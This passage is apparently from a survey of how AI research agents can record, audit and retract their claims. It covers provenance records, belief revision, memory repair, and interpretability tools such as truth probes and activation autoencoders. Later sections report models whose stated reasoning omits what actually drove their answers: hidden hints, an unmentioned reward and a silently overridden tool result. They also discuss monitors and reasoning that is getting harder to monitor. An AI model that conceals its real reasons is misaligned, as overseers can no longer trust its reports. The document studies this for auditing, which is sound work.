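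Some premises support a conclusion only when combined. For example, the claim that old mice repair their cells slowly because they lack P needs both "P falls with age" and "cells without P repair damage slowly". Two separate "supports" edges would make these look like independent arguments. Ma therefore includes a "synthesis" node that joins the premises before they support the conclusion.

Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether it saves reviewers time. An author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one large node, and an AI system can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma accepts both points but replies that a reviewer can at least challenge each link separately. Ma also expects authors to write most early blueprints after the research is done. These blueprints would show how the author now defends the result, which may differ from how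 the author reached it.

For the Protein P report, Yin and colleagues' proposed record would preserve the path to notebook 14 and the hypotheses that failed along the way. Science One would compare the sentence with the result table and tone it down if necessary. But it strips the evidence tags from the finished paper, so a reader needs the working files to trace the evidence. A blueprint would give the reader the argument directly, though it might cite "notebook 14" without linking to the data. None of the three designs includes a step that would reliably catch the missing values that notebook 14 read as zeros.

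### Real sources that do not support the claim

The reference check in Google's audit established only that the cited papers exist. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a real paper can still be cited for a claim it doesn't make. Rasheed and colleagues give a reason to expect this from research agents, which often search for papers by similarity of meaning. A paper that refutes a treatment's benefit is about the same treatment and symptom as one that confirms it, so the search may return either.

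Numbers have the same problem. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark of open research problems, along with all the files from each run. The researchers sampled 256 numbers from 18 papers. For each number, an annotator saw the passage and the three best matches in the agent's result files, and judged whether the number belonged to the result the passage described.

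Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 could be traced to the right result and 53 could not. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so this is not an error rate for the benchmark. Of the 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as values of something else. After adjusting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of all unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. In one case, a paper reported the baseline's score as the score of its new method. In another, the only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds.

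They conclude that the typical failure is a real number in the wrong place, not an invented one. This is plausible, but the 81% is less certain than it looks. When they searched the files for deliberately wrong numbers, made by shifting the last digits of real ones, 88% also matched something. An invented number would therefore often have matched something too, and an annotator could have labelled it as misattributed. The 1.57 may be such a case.

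Checking that a number appears somewhere in the output isn't enough, because that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result file. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it fits better than all ten.

Of the 85 numbers that this checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is poor evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. On papers not used for tuning, or on numbers set aside for testing, both methods accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

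Agents could avoid many of these errors by inserting values directly from their result files instead of retyping them. The share of numbers that were certified ranged from 76% in GPT-6 Astra's papers to 8% in those of the least traceable agents, which suggests that better record-keeping is possible.

### Length, storage and privacy

A record can contain everything an auditor needs and still be too long to read. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) try to solve this in *LEDGER* by organizing the record into layers. Their system copies the full transcript of an agent's session. A second agent then groups the events into small units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups those units into phases such as planning, execution and validation. A reviewer starts from a conclusion and opens only the parts of the record it is based on.

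In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent analysed air-quality data. A reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern to the plot and tables, and from there to a script that had crashed and its repairs. They did not test whether this makes reviewers faster or more accurate. The second agent decides which events belong together and what supports what, and it can be wrong, so a reviewer who relies on its summary without opening the transcript is trusting another AI system's interpretation.

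Size is a problem for software too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to run their checker on all 135 papers in the benchmark, but 16 came with more than 10 gigabytes of files, which exceeded their storage limit. The checker ran out of time on another 15 because their result files were so large. Yin and colleagues suggest storing identifiers and hashes for most files and detailed evidence links only for selected claims. This saves space, but someone has to decide in advance which claims an auditor will care about.

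Rasheed and colleagues argue that provenance graphs are worth the overhead, because automatic checks take milliseconds per claim and prevent serious mistakes later. They do not measure the overhead or the benefit for a research agent.

A detailed record may expose patient data, unpublished results or the names of laboratory staff. Yin and colleagues propose that a redacted record should hide a file's contents but still show that the file existed. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. Even with such a record, the auditor can't judge whether a hidden file supports a claim, so someone with access has to check that.

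Whoever keeps the record could change it. Digital signatures and linked hashes can make later changes detectable, but Wang and colleagues found no such protection in the published descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they compared. With those systems, an outside auditor has to trust whoever keeps the record.

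## Revising a belief and withdrawing what was built on it

Suppose a checker discovers that the code in notebook 14 read missing measurements as zeros. Several claims about Protein P now depend on a bad result. The system has to decide which to withdraw, which to keep, and how confident to be in those it keeps. Logicians and computer scientists studied this problem decades before language models had memory, and current systems reuse much of their work.

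### Bayes' rule, AGM and truth maintenance

Bayes' rule deals with degrees of confidence. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

In the earlier example, a result four times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false multiplied the odds by four, raising the probability from 20% to 50%. If that result later proves invalid, the system should divide the odds by four, which returns the probability to 20%. It can do this only if it recorded the factor of four and the result it came from, not just the 50%.

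Many stores hold plain sentences without probabilities. The AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, covers this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its three operations on a set of beliefs *K*. Expansion (*K* + *p*) adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing. Contraction (*K* ÷ *p*) removes *p*, along with enough other sentences that *p* no longer follows from the rest. Revision (*K* ∗ *p*) adds *p* and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion:

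*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Retracting a claim is a contraction. If the system withdraws "P falls with age", whether P falls with age is an open question again. Revising by the opposite claim would commit the system to "P does not fall with age", and the fault in notebook 14 is not evidence for that.

When a system gives up a belief, logic alone often doesn't determine which other beliefs it must give up. Suppose a system believes that every protein in a certain family falls with age and that P belongs to the family. If it has to give up "P falls with age", it must also give up at least one of these two beliefs. In AGM, a ranking of beliefs determines the choice. Gärdenfors proposed keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so the system would usually keep a general law over a single fact.

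AGM also has a disputed rule called Recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief that was removed with it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The book turns out to be a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

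Models that separate basic beliefs from derived ones avoid this problem, because a derived belief disappears when it loses its support. In these models, two agents with the same beliefs can also respond differently to the same correction. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her to vote against it. An auditor who had compared their beliefs but not their reasons would have found no difference between them.

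*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records the reasons for its beliefs. Each belief has one or more justifications, each listing the beliefs it uses. When the program retracts a hypothesis, it updates only the beliefs that depended on that hypothesis. When two beliefs conflict, the program can trace their justifications back to the assumptions responsible and retract one of them, instead of undoing its latest steps one by one.

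Both AGM and truth maintenance require beliefs to be explicit sentences. Foster notes that this makes AGM hard to apply to AI agents.

### One retraction through five claims

Here are five claims from an invented study of Protein P, with the effect of the error in notebook 14.

| Claim | Rests on | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Old mice have 40% less P than young mice | Notebook 14 | Withdrawn |
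| P falls with age | The 40% figure, or separate measurements by another laboratory | Kept |
| Cells without P repair damage slowly | Notebook 22 | Kept |
| Loss of P slows repair in old mice | "P falls with age" and "cells without P repair damage slowly", together | Kept |
| Restoring P in old mice takes a 67% increase | The 40% figure | Withdrawn |

The 40% figure has no other support, so the system withdraws it and checks the two claims that used it. The 67% increase (from 60% of the young level back to 100%) has lost its only support, so the system withdraws it too. The other laboratory's measurements still support the claim that P falls with age, so that claim stays. The search ends there because the explanation of slow repair still has both of its premises.

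If a system deleted everything downstream of notebook 14, it would lose four of the five claims, two of which still have good support. If it deleted only the 40% figure, it might still plan a treatment around the 67% increase.

The claim that P falls with age should still become less certain. If its probability started at 50% and each support multiplied the odds by four, it was 94% with both supports and is 80% with one. A system that only marks beliefs as accepted or not accepted won't show this drop.

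The second support also has to be independent. If the other laboratory used the same faulty code, the claim should be withdrawn. A claim also cannot help support itself. For example, an agent might explain slow repair in old mice partly by the decline of P, then write that the slow repair "confirms the decline of P". Doyle's method rules out such circular support by requiring every belief to have a well-founded basis.

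*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that handles such cases. The protocol keeps beliefs whose justifications don't involve the faulty premise. It tries to rederive beliefs that partly depend on the premise, and gives each one it restores a new set of justifications that excludes the premise.

Language models don't reliably work out by themselves which conclusions should change when a premise is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose among three candidates. The rule was to pick the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. In half of the cases, the candidate with priority also had the highest score, so it was still the right choice after the researchers withdrew its priority. The models had all chosen correctly at first, but after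 the withdrawal they kept the right answer in only 46.7% of these cases. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time.

Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the models treated the candidate as excluded when it had only lost its priority. Telling them to review the remaining evidence improved the score on such cases by about three percentage points across four datasets. These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But a short program that follows recorded supports makes no such mistakes if the record is complete, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model.

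### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Such a program needs a record of beliefs and the reasons for them, but most agents don't keep one in a usable form. In July 2026, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires an agent to keep such a record.

The agent works with a registry of hypotheses. Each entry contains a statement, an observation that would test it, the hypotheses it came from, and the agent's current probability that it is true. Every change adds an event to the hypothesis's log. The registry records the event's author, links the event by hash to the previous one, and never overwrites or deletes anything. Software computes the current probability and state by replaying the log.

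Each hypothesis is in one of five states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has stated the hypothesis and a starting probability |
| Under test | The agent is gathering evidence |
| Supported | The agent has accepted it, at a probability of 0.8 or above |
| Refuted | The agent has rejected it, at a probability of 0.2 or below |
| Dormant | The agent has shelved it and given a reason |

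To change a probability, the agent has to attach evidence. It states the kind of evidence, such as a simulation or a paper, and whether it supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive. It also gives a new probability and a written reason. For a computation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. If it doesn't, the evidence goes into the log as insufficient and the probability stays the same. The registry rejects any verdict whose probability hasn't reached the threshold.

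One hypothesis enters the registry with a probability of 0.35. The agent attaches a piece of evidence that passes the gate and lowers that probability to 0.16. This is below 0.2, so the registry allows the agent to mark the hypothesis as refuted.

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to check the size of that change. The odds went from 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, to 0.16/0.84, or 0.19. The agent therefore treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, and the auditor can ask whether the evidence is that strong. The outcome also depended on the starting probability. If that had been 0.45, the same evidence would have lowered it only to 0.22, and the registry would have rejected the refutation.

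### What the visible updates show

The protocol's developers tested it on three questions in materials science, each about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. They gave the same research goal, computational tools and language model (GPT-5.5) to a planning-style agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and replans. Each agent had three runs.

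The planning-style agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. With the protocol, the step after a piece of evidence was a belief update 78% of the time. But the counting method favours the protocol. When an agent used the protocol's tool to attach evidence and the probability changed, that one call counted as both evidence and a belief update. The planning-style agent had no such tool, so its belief updates counted only if GPT-5.5 classified something in its free text as an explicit update. The comparison shows that agents record their beliefs when their tools require it, but it didn't measure whether the protocol led to better answers.

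The logs do contain real revisions. The agent gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, then later refuted it and lowered the probability to 0.14. It proposed a refined version at 0.58 and refuted that too, lowering it to 0.18. Its final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. However, those rules describe the model of atomic forces, and nobody has checked whether they hold for real materials.

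The agent estimates the probabilities itself and certifies its own evidence. An agent could run notebook 14, certify the analysis, raise the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.85 and mark the claim as supported. The log would be complete, but the claim would still rest on missing values. The developers suggest replacing the agent's certificate with automatic checks where possible, or adding an independent agent to review the evidence.

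Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The developers suggest that the agent may have been good at judging which hypotheses deserved a high starting probability, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Hypotheses the agent made by merging others are a particular concern because they started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". If a merged hypothesis includes all of its parents' claims, it can't be more probable than the least probable parent. With two independent parents at 0.85 each, the merged hypothesis would be at 0.72. The registry doesn't check this, because it accepts whatever number the agent gives.

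The protocol also cannot carry out the retraction of notebook 14, because none of its seven tools withdraws evidence. The agent could attach new evidence against the affected hypothesis, but it would have to find and correct the descendants of that hypothesis one at a time.

### Whether a belief-keeping scaffold helps

In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success, which might suggest that such a protocol isn't worth having. Its developers accept that it can't replace a capable model, and their results support this. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached any results as evidence.

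But a scaffold can make an agent's reasoning easier to check without improving its answers. The two scaffolds used to get the 1.5% figure don't make the agent record and test its beliefs, and one that does might improve the answers too.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores beliefs as predictions that can fail, in the form "under condition *C*, action *A* leads to result *Y*." In its example, an agent heats compound X to 100 °C and the compound unexpectedly decomposes. The agent forms the hypothesis that heating above about 80 °C causes this, but it can't use the hypothesis to guide decisions until separate episodes and different samples support it. The observation that suggested the hypothesis is never enough by itself.

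Before each experiment, the system fixes which results would count for and against the hypothesis. If a counterexample appears later, the system narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the system stops using the rule in decisions but keeps its record, so that later support can restore it. The system retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support. A success that came from following a rule doesn't count as new evidence for it, so an agent can't cite its own reliance on a belief as support for that belief.

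In ALFWorld, a simulated household, EvoBelief raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The comparison agent was the same except that learned rules could not guide it. In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal-difficulty tasks and the other agents completed none. Simulations return a result at once, but in a biology laboratory, where one test can take weeks, a rule that needs several independent tests could go unused for months.

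### Limiting what a weak source can change

Standard AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, even when it contradicts existing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers variants that accept only credible inputs. AI agents need a similar check because they read web pages and each other's notes, which may be unreliable.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory called Nous, which keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as which database a software project uses. Each incoming statement has a reliability *r*, the assumed probability that it reports the true value. Nous sets it to the lower of two scores:

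*r* = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score reflects how far the system trusts the channel, and the content score reflects how confident the wording sounds. So confident wording can't raise a web page's score above the limit for web pages. This limit matters because confident wording is easy to fake. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, the model that scored wording gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

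With two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds on the value it asserts by *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.8, the factor is 4. At 0.5 it is 1, so the statement has no effect, however often the source repeats it. Below 0.5, each repetition makes the asserted value less likely. With three possible values, the same formula gives a break-even point of one third, so a cap of 0.5 isn't safe in every case.

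In a simulation, four trusted statements established a belief, and then up to 50 false ones arrived through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The belief never flipped in 400 trials. A memory that followed the majority had flipped by the tenth false statement, and one that kept the latest value flipped after the first.

The cap blocks true corrections as effectively as false claims. When accurate information came through a channel with a trust score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If a student with a low trust score reports the error in notebook 14, the system may ignore the report. A false claim can also get around the cap when a trusted tool repeats it, unless the memory traces the claim to its origin. Singh left a general mechanism for tracing claims this way to future work and assigned all the trust scores by hand.

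On a benchmark of ordinary conversations, keeping the latest value worked as well as the Bayesian update. People in those conversations rarely made conflicting statements that differed in reliability. Scientific sources conflict more often, so the update may be more useful for them.

### Memory tied to its dependencies

When a source fails, most agent memory systems don't trace the records that depend on it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing systems by deleting, correcting or invalidating source records. Between 70% and 94% of the affected records stayed available to the agent. Their own system withdraws every record that depends on the changed source, then rebuilds what it can and restores only the records that pass a check. If the dependency graph is complete, no invalid record stays in use. But the system restored only 5% to 45% of the records it considered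 for repair, depending on the benchmark and the type of change.

The graph is often incomplete because nobody declares dependencies in ordinary work. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) simulates long histories in which this causes problems. In one, a user mentions in the first session that a software library uses a model signed with a certain security key, and all three pass verification. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the memory still contains "the library passed", which was true when the agent wrote it. Other histories follow the same pattern with datasets, protocols, analyses and papers.

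Tether records exactly which versions a verdict depends on when the agent reaches it, because that information is usually in view at the time. Before each later use of the verdict, software searches the whole store for upstream failures. If it finds one, it shows the agent the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

| Memory | Objects published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
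|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Separate facts, discarding all older verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything. The agent with Tether wrongly published 0.5% of all the objects in the test, a total that includes those that had failed directly.

In these tests, the user stated each dependency in the message that asked for the verification. When the dependency came up in an earlier session instead, the agent published 9% of the objects with a failure upstream, and it published 22% when the dependency came up in a later session. Missing links caused nearly all of these errors. The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Wang and colleagues therefore advise that an agent keep verifying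 everything when the links are incomplete and even one failure would be unacceptable.

Tether also does not account for a second source of support, since an object in these tests passes only if everything beneath it passes. It would mark "P falls with age" as unsettled even though another laboratory's measurements support it. Rechecking a biological claim could require an experiment, whereas a software library needs only one more automatic check.

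When a record is small, rereading it may use fewer tokens than storing conclusions and revising them. In *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026), two small models answered questions about intensive-care records after a document changed. Repairing only the affected memory entries took one-tenth to one-fifth as many tokens as rebuilding the memory. But the whole process, including writing the memory initially, took about four times as many tokens as rereading the current documents.

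When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents was still cheapest. A system like Kosmos can't reread 1,500 papers at every step, but it could reread the few behind a doubtful claim.

### Rollback, and findings that have left the system

A system can roll back to a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved before the error, instead of tracing dependencies. The research system DiscoveryAgent does this. If notebook 14 ran in cycle 8 and someone finds the mistake after cycle 20, returning to the end of cycle 7 removes the 40% figure and everything it influenced, including effects that nobody recorded. It also removes every sound result from those 13 cycles, such as the cell experiment in notebook 22.

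Retraction keeps the sound results but misses any dependency that isn't in the record, so it is the better choice when the record is thorough and the work would be hard to redo. Rollback is safer when nobody can tell how far an error spread, if someone knows when the error entered and the checkpoint covers the agent's files and context as well as its memory store. The log of what went wrong has to survive the rollback, or the system may make the same mistake again.

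Neither method reverses what an agent has already done. If an agent has paid a refund because of a false record, for example, revoking the record doesn't bring the money back. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MemTX*, a memory system that keeps track of such actions. When an agent retracts a belief, MemTX follows the recorded links to find everything that depends on it. It revokes dependent beliefs and sets summaries aside until the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. For an action that the agent can reverse, it logs an obligation to compensate. It logs all other actions as "leaked irreversible effects".

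When a belief is withdrawn, MemTX permanently revokes every belief that depends on it, even one that has a second source of support. The agent would have to enter "P falls with age" again as a new belief that cites only the other laboratory.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while a new belief is awaiting approval. For the riskiest tasks, the store must also contain at least one belief that has passed every check, though this need not be the belief behind the action. Li and colleagues examined 5.5 million states of a simplified version and found no violation of these rules. This result doesn't show that the approved beliefs are true or that anyone carries out the compensation.

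Foster recommends that services tell agents which actions can be undone, and that agents require stronger justification for actions that can't. A research system can't undo the release of a finding, so releasing one should require the stronger justification. After a report on Protein P goes out, a company may order a compound because of it, another laboratory may begin an experiment, and another AI system may store the claim with the report as its source. Their records may not mention notebook 14, so they won't know what to correct from a notice that lists only the notebook. The notice has to list the claims that failed, and someone has to know who received the report. A later model may also learn the claim from the report during training, and deleting the original entry would not remove the claim from that model's weights.

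## Beliefs held inside the model

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers gave it a simple arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

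A provenance graph of this exchange would probably link the answer to the tool call, because the log contains no other calculation, even though the answer came from the model's own calculation. That calculation happened to be better than the tool's, but a research agent could just as easily rely on an outdated belief about a gene instead of a new measurement.

### How often stated reasons leave out the real one

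The easiest way to find out what a model relied on is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Researchers test whether the chain of thought reveals this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that it did so in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

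In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models may mean little.

In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking text but 28.6% of the final answers. A memory store that keeps only final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments.

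Real prompts rarely contain a planted hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour on ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 attempts. An agent choosing which hypothesis to test next could have the same bias towards the top of a list, and its stated reason would still look sensible.

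In another case, the model's background knowledge overrode its instructions. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote the peace-seeking version only 3 times. A correction in a memory store could fail in the same way if it contradicts something the model learned thoroughly in training.

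Newer models may be harder to read. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The high rates for some open-weight models therefore may not hold for the strongest current models.

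### Probes for truth

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes one activation and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true.

To build one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run the model on each statement and save the activation *h* at the last token. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that

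*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If a new statement, "P falls with age", gives *p* = 0.9, its activation resembles those of the true statements.

The usual test of a probe is to train it on one topic and try it on another. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that probes trained on one set of simple factual statements also worked on others. But *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that earlier probes failed when "not" was added to the statements. A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data, so if the false ones are also stranger, it may learn to detect strangeness.

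A new scientific finding is particularly hard to check with a probe, because the probe's training labels have to come from settled facts. The probe can show at most that the model represents the finding the way it represents a settled fact. If the model is confidently wrong about Protein P, even a perfect probe would give the claim a high score.

Probes take little enough compute to run on a great deal of text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the term "Reasoning Theater" for models settling on an answer early and then continuing to write reasoning as if they had not, and cites a 2026 study that used probes to show this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a linear probe is less able to invent information than a language model, though it may miss anything the model stores in a more complicated form.

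### Translating activations into text

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces an open-ended description of an activation. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z* about it. The second sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average squared error

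*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. They report the quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The idea is that if a second model can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the same information. But the formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first train the NLA on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps its output in ordinary English. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score still went up.

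Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can recover information that a model has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original document.

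NLA descriptions can also help trace a belief to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

However, the descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The unreliable details are a problem in science, where an auditor usually wants to know about a specific protein or number. The researchers could check only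 claims about the input text, because nobody has an independent way to confirm what the model was thinking.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that reconstructing activations better did not necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better.

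NLAs are also impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation. A Kosmos run processes far more than 10,000 tokens.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model knows that it is being tested. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a single lightly fine-tuned copy of the model. The oracle is more convenient for an auditor who already has a question. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave made-up answers with great confidence.

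### Whether the model uses what it represents

Probes and NLAs can show that information is present in an activation, but the model may not use it. For instance, a model reading a paper may represent the journal's name and still reach the same conclusion whatever the journal is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies evidence from observation alone as association, the weakest of three levels.

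In one case that Karvonen and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give values from 2 to 9, although the code gives 2 to 11. The misleading input names caused the error, which the model made in 26 of 30 attempts but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs *a* and *b*.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts, each with a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus could use NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into components with short labels. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than from reading the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly connected the two only 0.6% of the time.

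This result is serious for anyone who hopes to audit reliance by reading activations. The same kinds of tools had done well on models deliberately trained to hide something. A hidden goal stands out because the prompt doesn't mention it, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt among many other things. All the behaviours in the test had causes that someone could find by editing the prompt, so the tools might do better or worse on behaviours whose causes can't be found that way.

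To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They save an activation from the second run, put it in the same place in the first run, and compare the new output with the original. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation affects the answer.

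Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to make a similar change. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the result is fairly good evidence that the model had been using its belief about the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

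A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the researchers tried to make it plan for "mouse" instead. Adding the difference worked about half the time, but replacing the whole activation had no effect. The plan might have been spread over several tokens or stored mainly at another layer. An auditor who tried only the replacement could have wrongly concluded that the model had no plan.

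### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they interact. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

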